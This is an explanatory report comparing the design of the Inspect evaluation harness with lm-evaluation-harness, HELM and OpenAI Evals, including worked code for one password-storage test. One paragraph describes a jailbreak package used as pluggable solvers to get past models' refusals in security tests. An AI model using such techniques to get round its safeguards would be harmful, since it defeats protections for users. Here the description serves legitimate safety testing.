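# The Inspect evaluation framework: its design compared with lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and OpenAI Evals

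## What an evaluation harness is and why these four were built

Inspect is an open-source Python framework for testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable of these models, released Inspect in May 2024. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Inspect is an evaluation harness, software that feeds test items to a model, collects the outputs, scores them and reports the results. Three well-known harnesses came before it: lm-evaluation-harness, or lm-eval, from EleutherAI, a research group that also trains and publishes open models; HELM, from Stanford University; and Evals, from OpenAI.

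### One question, from dataset to score

A practice dataset in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation tests whether a model gives sound cybersecurity advice. One of its questions is how to store passwords for an authentication system, and the expected answer is to use strong hashing algorithms with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. Evaluators call the question the input and the expected answer the target, and together they form a sample. In Inspect, a task consists of a dataset of samples, a solver, which is code that produces an answer to each sample, and a scorer, which is code that grades that answer against the target.

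The solver here only puts an instruction in front of the question and sends both to the model. The instruction tells the model to reply in a few words as a computer security expert would. The request goes through a provider, which can be a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a program on the evaluator's own machine that runs a downloaded model.

Suppose the model replies, "Use bcrypt, with a separate salt for each user." The reply is correct, but a program that looks for the target's exact wording would mark it wrong. So the scorer calls a grader model to check whether the reply matches the target. The model under test grades its own reply unless the evaluator names a different grader.

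Once every sample has a score, the harness computes metrics, which summarize the scores across the whole set. If the model got 80 of 100 questions right, its accuracy is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04. The standard error measures how far the accuracy might move with other questions of the same kind. Models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so an evaluator may run several epochs, or passes over the dataset. The harness also keeps a transcript of every sample, which records the messages, tool calls and results in order.

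On multiple-choice questions, the harness can skip the written answer and compare the log-probability of each option, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that text. The option with the highest value counts as the model's choice. This needs no grader, but the provider must return log-probabilities, and many companies' interfaces do not, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper, written by the developers of lm-eval, traces most of the difficulty in this field to what it calls the Key Problem: people can put one idea into many different words, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the very models under test. Multiple choice avoids the problem by narrowing the answers. Grading with a model leaves the problem in place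 and produces some errors, while human graders are slow and expensive and also make mistakes.

Other tests require the model to carry out a task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard format in computer security, the player explores a machine to find a hidden string of text. The model works as an agent, repeatedly calling a tool such as the Linux command line and getting the result until it submits an answer. Running commands that a model wrote is risky, so the harness runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The prompt, the tools and the number of attempts all affect how much of its ability the model shows, and evaluators call these choices elicitation.

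### Why the code behind a score matters

For years many research teams wrote their own test code, which looks easy to program, but small differences in the code change the results. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. In the first ("cloze"), the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities of the full answers. In the second, the prompt also lists the options with letters. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the first style and 81.3% with the second. Llama-2-7B's score barely changed, from 43.5% to 42.8%, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Mixtral's lead over Llama was therefore 13.2 points with the first style and 38.5 with the second, and many papers never report which style they used.

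Scores also depend on how they are averaged. MMLU, a popular exam benchmark, covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions, and an average over all questions differs by several percentage points from an average of the subject scores. Biderman and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compared the HELM, lm-eval and original implementations of MMLU. The scores differed widely, and even the ranking of the models changed.

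According to its *Evaluating LLMs*, EleutherAI built lm-eval because papers often left out the code or detail that others needed to repeat a result, and results from one codebase did not carry over to another. EleutherAI wanted one place where researchers could test any causal language model (one that predicts each next piece of text from what came before) on exactly the same inputs. It also wanted to save people from repeatedly programming the same few-shot tests, in which the prompt opens with a few solved examples.

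### lm-eval, HELM and OpenAI Evals

The citation in HELM's founding paper dates the harness to 2021. EleutherAI did not limit it to open models, but scoring by log-probability suits models that a researcher can download and run, and academic work on such models became its main use. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval* package page, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, runs on the harness, and hundreds of papers and companies such as NVIDIA and Cohere have used it. Around the time Inspect appeared, EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* listed studies that had used the harness to test new model architectures and build new benchmarks.

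Biderman and colleagues describe lm-eval as an orchestration library for running any benchmark on any model reproducibly. They take no position on which benchmarks matter, but they do have views on how to run them, and each benchmark comes with a default configuration that advanced users can change.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) started by asking what the field ought to measure. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) first sets out a taxonomy of scenarios and metrics, then selects which to implement. A scenario combines a task, a subject domain and a language. The paper places the EleutherAI harness among earlier "collections of datasets", in which each dataset had one standard metric, usually accuracy. HELM had seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is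 right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, with 16 core scenarios and 26 aimed at particular skills or risks. On the core scenarios, it obtained results for 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric.

The HELM evaluation took 4,939 runs, more than 17 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones. Before HELM, the average model had been evaluated on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. In the policy brief *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models*, Bommasani, Zhang and colleagues offered the results to policymakers and the public as well as to researchers.

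The comparison depended on treating every model alike, so Liang and colleagues gave all of them the same fairly simple five-shot prompts. They wrote that better prompting would surely raise some scores and might change the findings, but left that to future work. HELM in its original form therefore measures how models compare under equal treatment rather than the most each can do.

OpenAI's harness, *Evals*, followed in 2023; the repository index ecosyste.ms dates its creation to 23 January. OpenAI's early description presented it as a framework for evaluating OpenAI models, with an open registry of benchmarks, and the company aimed to let people build a test with as little code as possible. Contributors place their test logic and data under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, and OpenAI reserves the right to use the data to improve its own services. These terms would fit an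 aim of collecting tests from customers, though the early description did not state one. The scope later widened to models in general and to systems built from them, including, in a later OpenAI description, tool-using agents.

### What AISI and Allaire set out to do

The main developer of Inspect is J.J. Allaire, founder of the data science software company RStudio. He wrote Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI. Its code repository dates from 14 November 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, six months before the public release.

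The goals stated at Inspect's release were mostly about cooperation. The UK government's press release of 10 May, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), presented Inspect as a library that start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments could use to test individual models' knowledge, reasoning and autonomous capabilities. The government hoped for a consistent approach to safety evaluations around the world. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of a "shared, accessible approach" and a building block for other institutes. The AI Security Institute's *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect* covers the technical side in one sentence, which lists prompt engineering, tool usage, multi-turn dialogue and model-graded evaluations. Later in 2024, Allaire's *Case Study*, an article for the open-source association OpenUK, again gave collaboration among researchers,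 safety organisations, governments and model providers as the main purpose.

Neither AISI nor Allaire explained in these texts why the existing harnesses were not enough, and no other statement from the time seems to explain it. Hogarth even named EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX among the projects that had inspired the release, and noted that such projects publish their evaluation code, but he did not mention EleutherAI's harness. AISI came closest to stating a need when it announced Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, and wrote that evaluators often struggle with implementation and lack shared standards of measurement. EleutherAI and Stanford had given much the same reason for their own projects, so it explains why a harness is useful but not why AISI needed a new one.

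The list of facilities is a better clue. Tools and long dialogues fit poorly with log-probability scoring and with HELM's fixed prompts, so AISI may well have judged that adapting an older harness would take more work than building a new one, though this is an inference.

A fuller account of the technical goals came in June 2025, a year after the release, when Husain (2025) published *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, notes on a guest lecture by Allaire written mostly in Husain's own words. According to the notes, Inspect is meant to make evaluations reproducible, especially large-scale tests of frontier models, by providing common tools and a simple way to run almost any benchmark with a single command. In the current documentation, that command is `inspect eval` followed by a file name and a model name, and switching from OpenAI's model to Google's requires a new model name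 and the right access key. HELM's `helm-run` does a similar job, so the ambition lies more in supporting almost any benchmark than in using a single command.

Another goal is to make parts reusable. Evaluators can put their own solvers and scorers into ordinary Python packages and use them across many tests. Allaire's example was an internal AISI package of jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques meant to get past a model's refusals. Each jailbreak is a solver that an evaluator can insert before the normal model call in an existing security test without changing the rest of the test.

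Allaire described Inspect at two levels. At the high level, it is a set of ready-made components. An evaluator picks a dataset, a solver and a scorer and has a working test in a few lines, whether it is a multiple-choice science exam or a capture-the-flag exercise with a command line in a sandbox. At the low level, it is a general interface to language models that provides one way to call any provider's model and handle its tools, along with caching (keeping replies for reuse), logging, metrics and parallel execution. Someone working at this level writes a Python function that adds messages to the conversation, calls the model in a loop and decides what to do with each tool call.

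The two views are compatible because such a function is a solver. It goes into a task next to a ready-made dataset and scorer, and the harness still records the run. This gives evaluators a lot of freedom, but it also means that two teams can run the same dataset in Inspect with different solvers and get scores that aren't comparable. Reproducibility here means that someone with the same code can repeat a run. That is a weaker standard than HELM's, which was to evaluate all 30 of its models in the same way.

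*Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a later post from the AI Security Institute, returns to the aim of a common base. In it, Allaire said he had wanted "a strong technical foundation for governments, researchers, and labs". There is some evidence that he got it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, dropped its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. AISI picked these examples for its own post, but moving a whole organisation's tests takes a lot of work, and few would do it without a practical reason.

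### The four projects in late 2026

Two of the four are under active development. EleutherAI released version 0.4.12 of its harness on 11 May 2026 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). The UK AI Security Institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, and the institute's *Changelog* lists version 0.3.287 with the date 31 October 2026.

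HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix what they can and accept notable new models and scenarios, but they no longer add features to the software or evaluations to the leaderboards. They also warn that some scenarios may break as outside providers change their interfaces or retire models.

OpenAI gave the same name to the open-source repository described above and to a hosted service for testing applications, which it came to recommend over the repository. OpenAI scheduled the service to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut down on 30 November, and its deprecation notice directs users to another tool, Promptfoo. The repository is not part of that shutdown. As of May 2025, the ecosyste.ms index listed the repository's last code change as December 2024. An automatically compiled listing by Enterprise DNA shows an update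 in April 2026, which is weak evidence of activity but enough to make "abandoned" too strong a word.

| Harness | First release | Maintainer | Intended user | Kind of test first supported | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 2021 | EleutherAI | Researchers comparing models | Few-shot academic benchmarks | Active |
| HELM | 2022 | Stanford CRFM; now volunteers | Researchers, policymakers, the public | Text scenarios with uniform prompts and several metrics | Maintenance mode since 1 June |
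| OpenAI Evals (repository) | 2023 | OpenAI | Developers using OpenAI's models | Prompts from a dataset, with graded completions | Open, with little recorded activity |
| Inspect | May 2024 | AISI and Meridian Labs | Governments, researchers, AI developers | Prompting, dialogue, tool use and model grading | Active |

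## Writing the test: datasets and task definitions

Benchmark datasets differ in format. One stores its questions in a column called `question` and another in `prompt`, and the right answer may be a letter, a number or a paragraph. An evaluator first has to convert the data into a format the harness can read.

### Samples and tasks in Inspect

Inspect turns each item into a `Sample`, whose only required field is the input. The input can be a plain string or a list of chat messages, which helps when a test should start in the middle of a conversation or include an image. The target holds either the literal answer or guidance for a grader model. For multiple-choice questions, `choices` holds the options and the target is a capital letter. The `metadata` field holds extra facts, such as topic or difficulty, which the evaluator can use to filter the questions or adapt a prompt. For agent tests,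 `files` lists what Inspect should copy into the sandbox, and `setup` holds a script to run there, with a time limit of five minutes according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets*. Because these fields belong to the sample, each challenge can start from a different state of the machine.

If the columns have the names Inspect expects, one line of code reads the file. If only the names differ, a `FieldSpec` maps them, for example `input="question"`. If the data needs other changes, the evaluator writes a function, usually called `record_to_sample`, that takes one row and returns a sample. HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, needs one because it stores the correct option as a number and Inspect expects a letter. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.dataset* specifies that the function can also return several samples from one row.

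The evaluator then writes a Python function that returns the test as a `Task` object and puts `@task` above it, which registers the function so that `inspect eval` can find it by name. Users can set the function's arguments on the command line with `-T`. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks*, a cybersecurity test takes three parameters: the system prompt, the grader's prompt and the grader model. A short script runs this one definition on two models with two values for each parameter, for a total of 16 runs.

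Evaluators who want to change a test that somebody else published can use `task_with()` to replace parts of the task, such as its solver or sandbox, without editing the source code. The function modifies the original task object, so an evaluator who makes two variants from one object ends up with the same task twice.

### One question in four formats

Suppose a file called `passwords.jsonl` holds one question, and gives the position of the right answer counted from zero:

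```json
{"question": "Which of these should a website use to store passwords?",
 "options": ["MD5", "CRC32", "bcrypt", "Base64"], "answer": 2}
```

(In the real file, each record takes up a single line.) The Inspect version, without its import lines, is:

```python
def record_to_sample(record):
    return Sample(
        input=record["question"],
        choices=record["options"],
        target="ABCD"[record["answer"]],
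    )

@task
def passwords(option_seed: int | None = None):
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("passwords.jsonl", record_to_sample,
                             shuffle_choices=option_seed),
        solver=multiple_choice(),
        scorer=choice(),
        version=1,
    )
```

The file sets the data and the grading. The wording of the prompt comes from Inspect's built-in `multiple_choice()` solver, not from the file. The person running the test picks the model and can also change the temperature, the number of epochs or the whole solver from the command line. Changing the dataset, the scorer or the metrics requires Python code or a parameter that the task's author has provided, like `option_seed` here.

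In lm-eval, the same test is a YAML file, a plain-text format of names and values:

```yaml
task: passwords
dataset_path: json
dataset_kwargs:
  data_files:
    test: passwords.jsonl
test_split: test
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nA. {{options[0]}}\nB. {{options[1]}}\nC. {{options[2]}}\nD. {{options[3]}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: ["A", "B", "C", "D"]
doc_to_target: answer
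metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

`doc_to_text` is a prompt template in which the harness replaces each name in double braces with the value from the record. Here the reader can see every character of the prompt except a space that the harness inserts before the answer. Because of that space, lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* advises against ending the template with one.

As a shortcut in the current harness, a task author can also name the columns and write `formats: mcqa`, and the harness builds the lettered layout. A user can then pick another layout by adding `@cloze` or `@generate` to the task's name. Changes of this kind shifted scores in Biderman and colleagues' comparison of prompt styles, but the command now at least shows which layout the user asked for.

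HELM splits the test into two pieces of Python, again without imports:

```python
class PasswordScenario(Scenario):
    name = "passwords"
    description = "Storing passwords"
    tags = ["question answering"]

    def get_instances(self, output_path):
        instances = []
        for line in open("passwords.jsonl"):
            row = json.loads(line)
            references = [
                Reference(Output(text=option),
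                          tags=[CORRECT_TAG] if i == row["answer"] else [])
                for i, option in enumerate(row["options"])
            ]
            instances.append(Instance(input=Input(text=row["question"]),
                                      references=references,
                                      split=TEST_SPLIT))
        return instances

@run_spec_function("passwords")
def get_passwords_run_spec():
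    return RunSpec(
        name="passwords",
        scenario_spec=ScenarioSpec(class_name="my_scenario.PasswordScenario"),
        adapter_spec=get_multiple_choice_adapter_spec(
            method=ADAPT_MULTIPLE_CHOICE_JOINT,
            instructions="Answer with the letter of the correct option.",
            input_noun="Question",
            output_noun="Answer",
            max_train_instances=0,
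        ),
        metric_specs=get_exact_match_metric_specs(),
        groups=["passwords"],
    )
```

The scenario class supplies the questions. The run specification sets the prompt, the number of solved examples (none here) and the metrics. "Joint" means that all the options appear in one prompt. HELM's *Adding New Scenarios* directs authors to copy a ready-made multiple-choice example. A user who types `passwords:model=openai/gpt2` gets the author's settings. Some run specifications accept arguments, such as the subject in `mmlu:subject=anatomy,model=openai/gpt2`, an example from HELM's *Run Entries*. Having the author set the prompt suits HELM's original aim of treating every model alike.

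OpenAI's basic templates cannot use the original record, because they expect a finished prompt. The evaluator has to write a new data file:

```json
{"input": "Which of these should a website use to store passwords?\nA. MD5\nB. CRC32\nC. bcrypt\nD. Base64\nReply with one letter.", "ideal": "C"}
```

A registry entry then connects the file to a grading template:

```yaml
passwords:
  id: passwords.dev.v0
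  description: Storing passwords
  metrics: [accuracy]
passwords.dev.v0:
  class: evals.elsuite.basic.match:Match
  args:
    samples_jsonl: passwords/samples.jsonl
```

This follows OpenAI's instructions for authors, in a copy hosted by the software company Spice AI. The user runs `oaieval` with a model name and `passwords`. This format is the easiest of the four to learn, and it sets the question's exact wording. But the data file doesn't mark the four options as options, so the `Match` template can't reorder them or compare their probabilities.

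### Configuration files against code

A YAML file is easy to check, even for someone who doesn't program. When an author edits the prompt, comparing the old and new files shows exactly which words changed. Large benchmarks also stay compact because one file can inherit from another. The file for MMLU's anatomy section, for example, needs only its own name, the name of its data and a line that includes the shared template. In lm-eval, every YAML key corresponds to a field with a declared type, and `lm-eval validate` checks a file before any model runs.

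OpenAI relied on configuration even more. At the time of Spice AI's copy, it accepted contributions of new model-graded tests written in YAML, but not tests with custom code. It gave no reason there, but the rule made sense for a public registry because reviewing strangers' code is slow and running it is risky.

A configuration file can only express what the designers of its format foresaw. The tutorial in Inspect's documentation has a small test on capital cities in which the model may either answer or reply `NEED_HINT`. If it asks for the hint, a custom solver takes one from the sample's metadata, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. None of the four request types in lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* covers this exchange, because each works on text that the harness prepares in advance, while the second message here depends on the model's first reply.

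Authors can add some flexibility by inserting Python functions into the YAML to clean data, build prompts or compute metrics, or they can define the whole task in a Python class. But readers then have to follow two files in two languages, which removes much of the advantage of using YAML.

Inspect's developers started with code and added configuration files. A YAML file, passed with `--run-config`, can hold the task's name and parameters, the model, the temperature, the solver and the limits. The command `inspect log export-config` writes such a file from a finished run, so a research team can publish its settings. A dataset on Hugging Face can also include an `eval.yaml` file, which Inspect uses to build a task without the user writing any Python.

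These files record a run well, but they don't contain the test itself. The run file only names the task, so two people with the same file may run different tests if they have different versions of the task's package. Settings can also come from a `.env` file, which is easy to forget. Inspect looks for it in the current folder and, if it isn't there, in the folders above. A temperature set in that file overrides the one in the task unless the user gives another on the command line.

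YAML looks like the better choice for a fixed set of exam questions, since the test is little more than its data and prompt. Dialogues and agents are hard to define without code. AISI wanted Inspect to support both kinds of test from the start, so Python was a sensible base, although reviewers have to read Python to find out what a test does.

### Apollo's objection about types

Python normally lets a program start even if one part passes text to another part that needs a number. Programmers can add type hints, which state what kind of data each function takes and returns, and a separate checker can use them to find many mismatches before the program runs. Catching mistakes early matters more for long tests, where a misspelt field name might only cause an error after hours of paid model calls.

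Apollo Research had built its own framework with type safety as a priority. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, written before AISI was renamed, it said one drawback of switching was that Inspect did not share this priority. Apollo expected such differences in architecture to persist and thought that, at worst, they could seriously slow its work. It switched anyway and was discussing improvements to type safety and configuration with the Inspect team.

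Inspect's own code now passes strict type checking, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Typing*. By default, though, evaluators can put any kind of data in a sample's metadata and in the store, which holds information that changes while a sample runs. For more safety, they can define a model in Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, and declare, for example, that `label_confidence` must be a number. Inspect then checks the metadata as it loads the dataset, and the evaluator's editor can catch a misspelt name. The same definitions also work for reading the finished logs.

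It is unclear whether Apollo's complaint led to these features. They address much of it, but only for evaluators who choose to use them, and as recently as October 2026 a release fixed a case in which the typed store skipped its checks. *A Call for Better Type Hints in AI Safety Tooling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Inspect "a great example" of good typing. This praise is compatible with Apollo's view, because a library can have precise type hints on its own functions and still accept untyped data from its users.

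### Shuffled options and changing datasets

Type checks don't catch data that is valid but has changed since the last run, such as answer options in a different order. Some models are biased towards a particular letter, so moving the right answer from C to A can change a score even though the question is the same. If the options move but the target stays at C, the harness marks correct answers as wrong.

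Inspect keeps answer choices in their original order unless the evaluator asks for a shuffle. When it shuffles them, it updates the target to match, and the evaluator can set a seed, a number that makes the random order repeatable. With `shuffle_choices=True` and no seed, two models evaluated in separate runs may get the choices in different orders. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, a blank option could shift the answer letters until the release of 31 October 2026, and Inspect now rejects any sample that has one.

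The other formats leave shuffling largely to the author. lm-eval's task configuration has no field for reordering options, so the author has to shuffle them in a preprocessing function and update the answer's index to match. The cloze layout doesn't need shuffling, because the prompt doesn't list the options. In the HELM example, the "correct" mark is attached to the option itself, so it stays with that option when the order changes. With OpenAI's `Match` template, anyone who reorders the options has to correct the letter in `ideal` by hand.

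Datasets change too, when their owners fix errors or remove questions. Inspect's `hf_dataset()` downloads a dataset from Hugging Face once and then reuses the saved copy, so two colleagues with identical code can have different questions because one downloaded the data a month earlier. Setting the `revision` option prevents this if it names one exact saved state. A branch name such as `main` is not enough, since the branch's contents can change. An lm-eval task can set the same option through `dataset_kwargs`. HELM's download helper skips files already on disk, which keeps the data consistent on one machine but doesn't ensure that a second machine has the same version. OpenAI's registry keeps the questions in the same repository as the test definitions, which is safer as long as the data is small enough to store there.

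Updating the harness can also change the prompt. In October 2026, Inspect's developers corrected the order of text and images in prompts from several built-in solvers, including `multiple_choice()`, and warned that scores on some tests with images might change. Someone who writes out the full template for an lm-eval test is less exposed to such changes.

Version numbers are meant to show such changes. In lm-eval, task authors put one under `metadata` and raise it after any breaking change. OpenAI put it in the test's name, as in `passwords.dev.v0`, and asked authors to raise it whenever they changed the test. Inspect has an optional `version` field, which it records in the log, and the Inspect Evals collection requires it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Task Versioning* defines a two-part label for tasks in that collection, such as 2-A. The number goes up when old and new scores may no longer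 be comparable, for instance after a change to the data, the prompt or the scoring. The letter advances when commands written for one version may fail with the other.

This is the most informative of the three schemes because it distinguishes changes that affect a test's results from changes that only affect the command needed to run it. All three still depend on a person noticing the change. If the owner of a dataset edits it on Hugging Face and the task doesn't specify a fixed revision, the questions change but the version number stays the same.

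## Connecting the test to a model

The `passwords` test from the last section has four options, and a harness can determine a model's answer in two ways. It can prompt the model for the letter of an option and read the reply, or it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The choice of method determines which models the harness can test and can change a score by many points.

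### Reading probabilities instead of text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write an answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. To score an answer that already exists, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

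log P(answer | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Suppose a model splits "bcrypt" into `b` and `crypt` and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Their logarithms, about -0.69 and -0.22, add up to the answer's log-probability of about -0.92, or a probability of 0.40. The model computes its predictions for every position at once, so one pass over the prompt and answer is enough to score the answer. As Biderman and colleagues explain, a question with four options needs at most four passes. If every option is a single token, such as a letter, it needs only one.

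lm-eval sends three types of request to a model, which EleutherAI defines as follows:

- `loglikelihood` takes a context and a continuation. It returns the continuation's log-probability, and also reports whether the model would have written exactly that text by always picking the most probable token.
- `loglikelihood_rolling` takes a whole text and returns its log-probability.
- `generate_until` takes a prompt and returns the text that the model writes before it reaches a stop sequence or a length limit.

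According to EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, the `multiple_choice` setting in the earlier YAML file is a shortcut that sends one `loglikelihood` request for each option.

Researchers use the rolling request to measure perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models divide text into tokens differently, so lm-eval instead reports perplexity per word and per byte, along with bits per byte. It also splits long documents into chunks. The model has little context for the first tokens of each chunk, which favours models that can read longer chunks.

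Comparing probabilities works well for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and so may not answer with a letter when asked for one. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model that ranks the correct letter above the other three but whose most probable next token is "Zygote". A harness marks this model correct if it compares the probabilities of the four letters, but gives it no credit if it checks the generated text.

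The prompt still affects the score. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured GPT-NeoX-20B at 72.4% when the harness compared the log-probabilities of the full answers, and at 26.5% when it listed the options and compared the log-probabilities of their letters. After reading the model's output, they concluded that the model couldn't follow the lettered format, even though it could do well on the questions.

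The main argument for written answers is that people use chatbots by reading what they write. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which written answers and probability comparisons gave different results on multiple-choice tests. Comparing probabilities directly after the question also gives a model no chance to work through it first, a serious drawback for current models that do much of their reasoning before answering.

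### Which closed models return the probabilities

To use `loglikelihood` through a company's interface, the harness sends the prompt with a candidate answer attached and needs the probability of each token it sent. An interface that reports probabilities only for tokens the model has written isn't enough. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* therefore requires a completions interface, which continues raw text, rather than a chat interface. The interface must also support the `logprobs` option and the `echo` option, which returns the prompt together with the reply.

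Most of the leading companies' models don't meet this requirement. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the guide to the version released on 31 August 2026, lists `generate_until` as the only request that works with OpenAI's chat interface, Anthropic's models and LiteLLM, a gateway to more than 100 providers. Meta's interface doesn't support log-probabilities either, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers*. The commercial services that work with `loglikelihood` are OpenAI's separate Completions interface, IBM's watsonx.ai and TextSynth. EleutherAI's example for the Completions interface is davinci-002, an old base model.

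These lists show what the harnesses support, which may be less than what a company offers. Still, an evaluator who relies on lm-eval can't compare answer probabilities on OpenAI's chat models or on Claude.

This rules out the standard lm-eval versions of many well-known tests, including HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, PIQA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA. An evaluator can still use the questions by asking the model to write the letter of its answer, with `@generate` in lm-eval or `multiple_choice()` in Inspect. The new score shouldn't go into a table beside older scores from log-probabilities. Perplexity can't be measured from written answers, because it is calculated from the probabilities of the text.

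### Answers of different lengths

Each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so long answers start at a disadvantage. Suppose answer A has a log-probability of -6.0 and is 12 bytes long, which in plain English text means 12 characters. Answer B has a log-probability of -8.0 and is 20 bytes long.

| | Total log-probability | Length | Log-probability per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
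| Answer A | **-6.0** | 12 bytes | -0.50 |
| Answer B | -8.0 | 20 bytes | **-0.40** |

A scores higher on the total, where it is about seven times as probable as B, but B scores higher per byte. If B is the correct answer, the same model gets the question wrong when scored on the total and right when scored per byte.

EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that lm-eval reports accuracy under both rules, as `acc` for the total and `acc_norm` for the per-byte figure. For most of its tests of GPT-3, OpenAI divided by the number of tokens instead. EleutherAI left this measure out because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If A has three tokens and B has four, they tie at -2.0 per token. If another model splits B into five tokens but gives each answer the same total as before, B scores higher, at -1.6.

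Another method subtracts the log-probability the answer has without the question. Say A scores -7.0 on its own and B scores -12.0. The question then raises A by 1.0 and B by 4.0, so B wins. This corrects for answers that are common phrases in any context, but it requires extra model calls. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 on three datasets, including ARC, and EleutherAI noted that the only justification OpenAI gave was better performance.

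None of these rules is correct for every test, so a paper has to state which one it used. The issue does not arise when the options are single letters, since they all have the same length.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard used lm-eval, while Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators. To find the cause, Hugging Face ran eight models through both implementations and HELM's. All three put five solved examples in the prompt.

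The prompts differed slightly. The lm-eval version left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", for instance. The bigger difference was in what each implementation counted as the model's answer:

| Implementation | How it found the answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| HELM | Letter that the model wrote | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
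| lm-eval, January 2023 | Most probable full answer, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points under lm-eval and scored below Falcon-40B, which it beat under the other two. GPT-NeoX-20B gained about seven points. A team that had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly could have compared their model's lm-eval score with the published one and concluded that the training had failed.

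Hugging Face traced the gap to the implementations, and mainly to how they extracted answers. That is probably right, but its experiment changed both the prompt and the method, so it can't show how much each contributed. A software fault may also have contributed. In the leaderboard's discussion on Hugging Face, a user said that version of lm-eval handled tokens in a way that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage, and later wrote that the scores seemed normal after two code changes. Such a fault would help explain why LLaMA-65B lost so much while Falcon-40B lost only three to four points.

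Contributors then changed lm-eval's version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face began to re-run the whole leaderboard. Biderman and colleagues write that versions of lm-eval before 0.4.0 scored the answers' text, so an old MMLU result should be reported with its lm-eval version number. A year later, the leaderboard's second edition used MMLU-Pro, a revised form of MMLU, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*.

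Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a new round of HELM tests that again used written answers. Every model received the same five examples per subject and had to write A, B, C or D. This method suits comparisons of open and closed models because every interface can return a letter, but it also means the test partly measures a model's ability to follow the format.

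Hugging Face considered choosing the implementation with the highest average score, because it thought this would best show what models can do. But it also noted that when the harness compares only the four letters, the model gets a hint about the form of the answer, which may help weak models too much.

### Inspect's provider layer

Inspect's built-in multiple-choice solver asks for a written letter, so the `passwords` test can run on a closed model or an open one. The user names the model in the command, not in the task file:

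```bash
inspect eval passwords.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval passwords.py --model vllm/meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct
```

The first command calls OpenAI's service. The second starts vLLM, a program for running open models quickly, on the evaluator's own hardware. The part of the model name before the first slash selects the provider, and the code for that provider translates between Inspect's format and the provider's.

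Solvers only deal with Inspect's format. To send another message, a solver adds a `ChatMessageUser` to the conversation and calls the model, whichever company runs it. Tool calls also come back in a common form. The translation can be fairly involved. For example, Meta's service signals a blocked prompt in three different ways, depending on how Inspect sent the request. Inspect converts all three to the stop reason `content_filter`, so evaluators who want to count blocked prompts don't have to write that code themselves.

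Inspect supports more than 20 providers, including the main AI companies, cloud services such as AWS Bedrock and Azure, and firms that host open models. Evaluators can often reach other providers through Inspect's OpenAI-compatible interface, because many services copy OpenAI's format. They can also use OpenRouter or LiteLLM, which pass requests on to many other services. If none of these works, a developer can write an extension in Python, which can also provide access to unreleased models.

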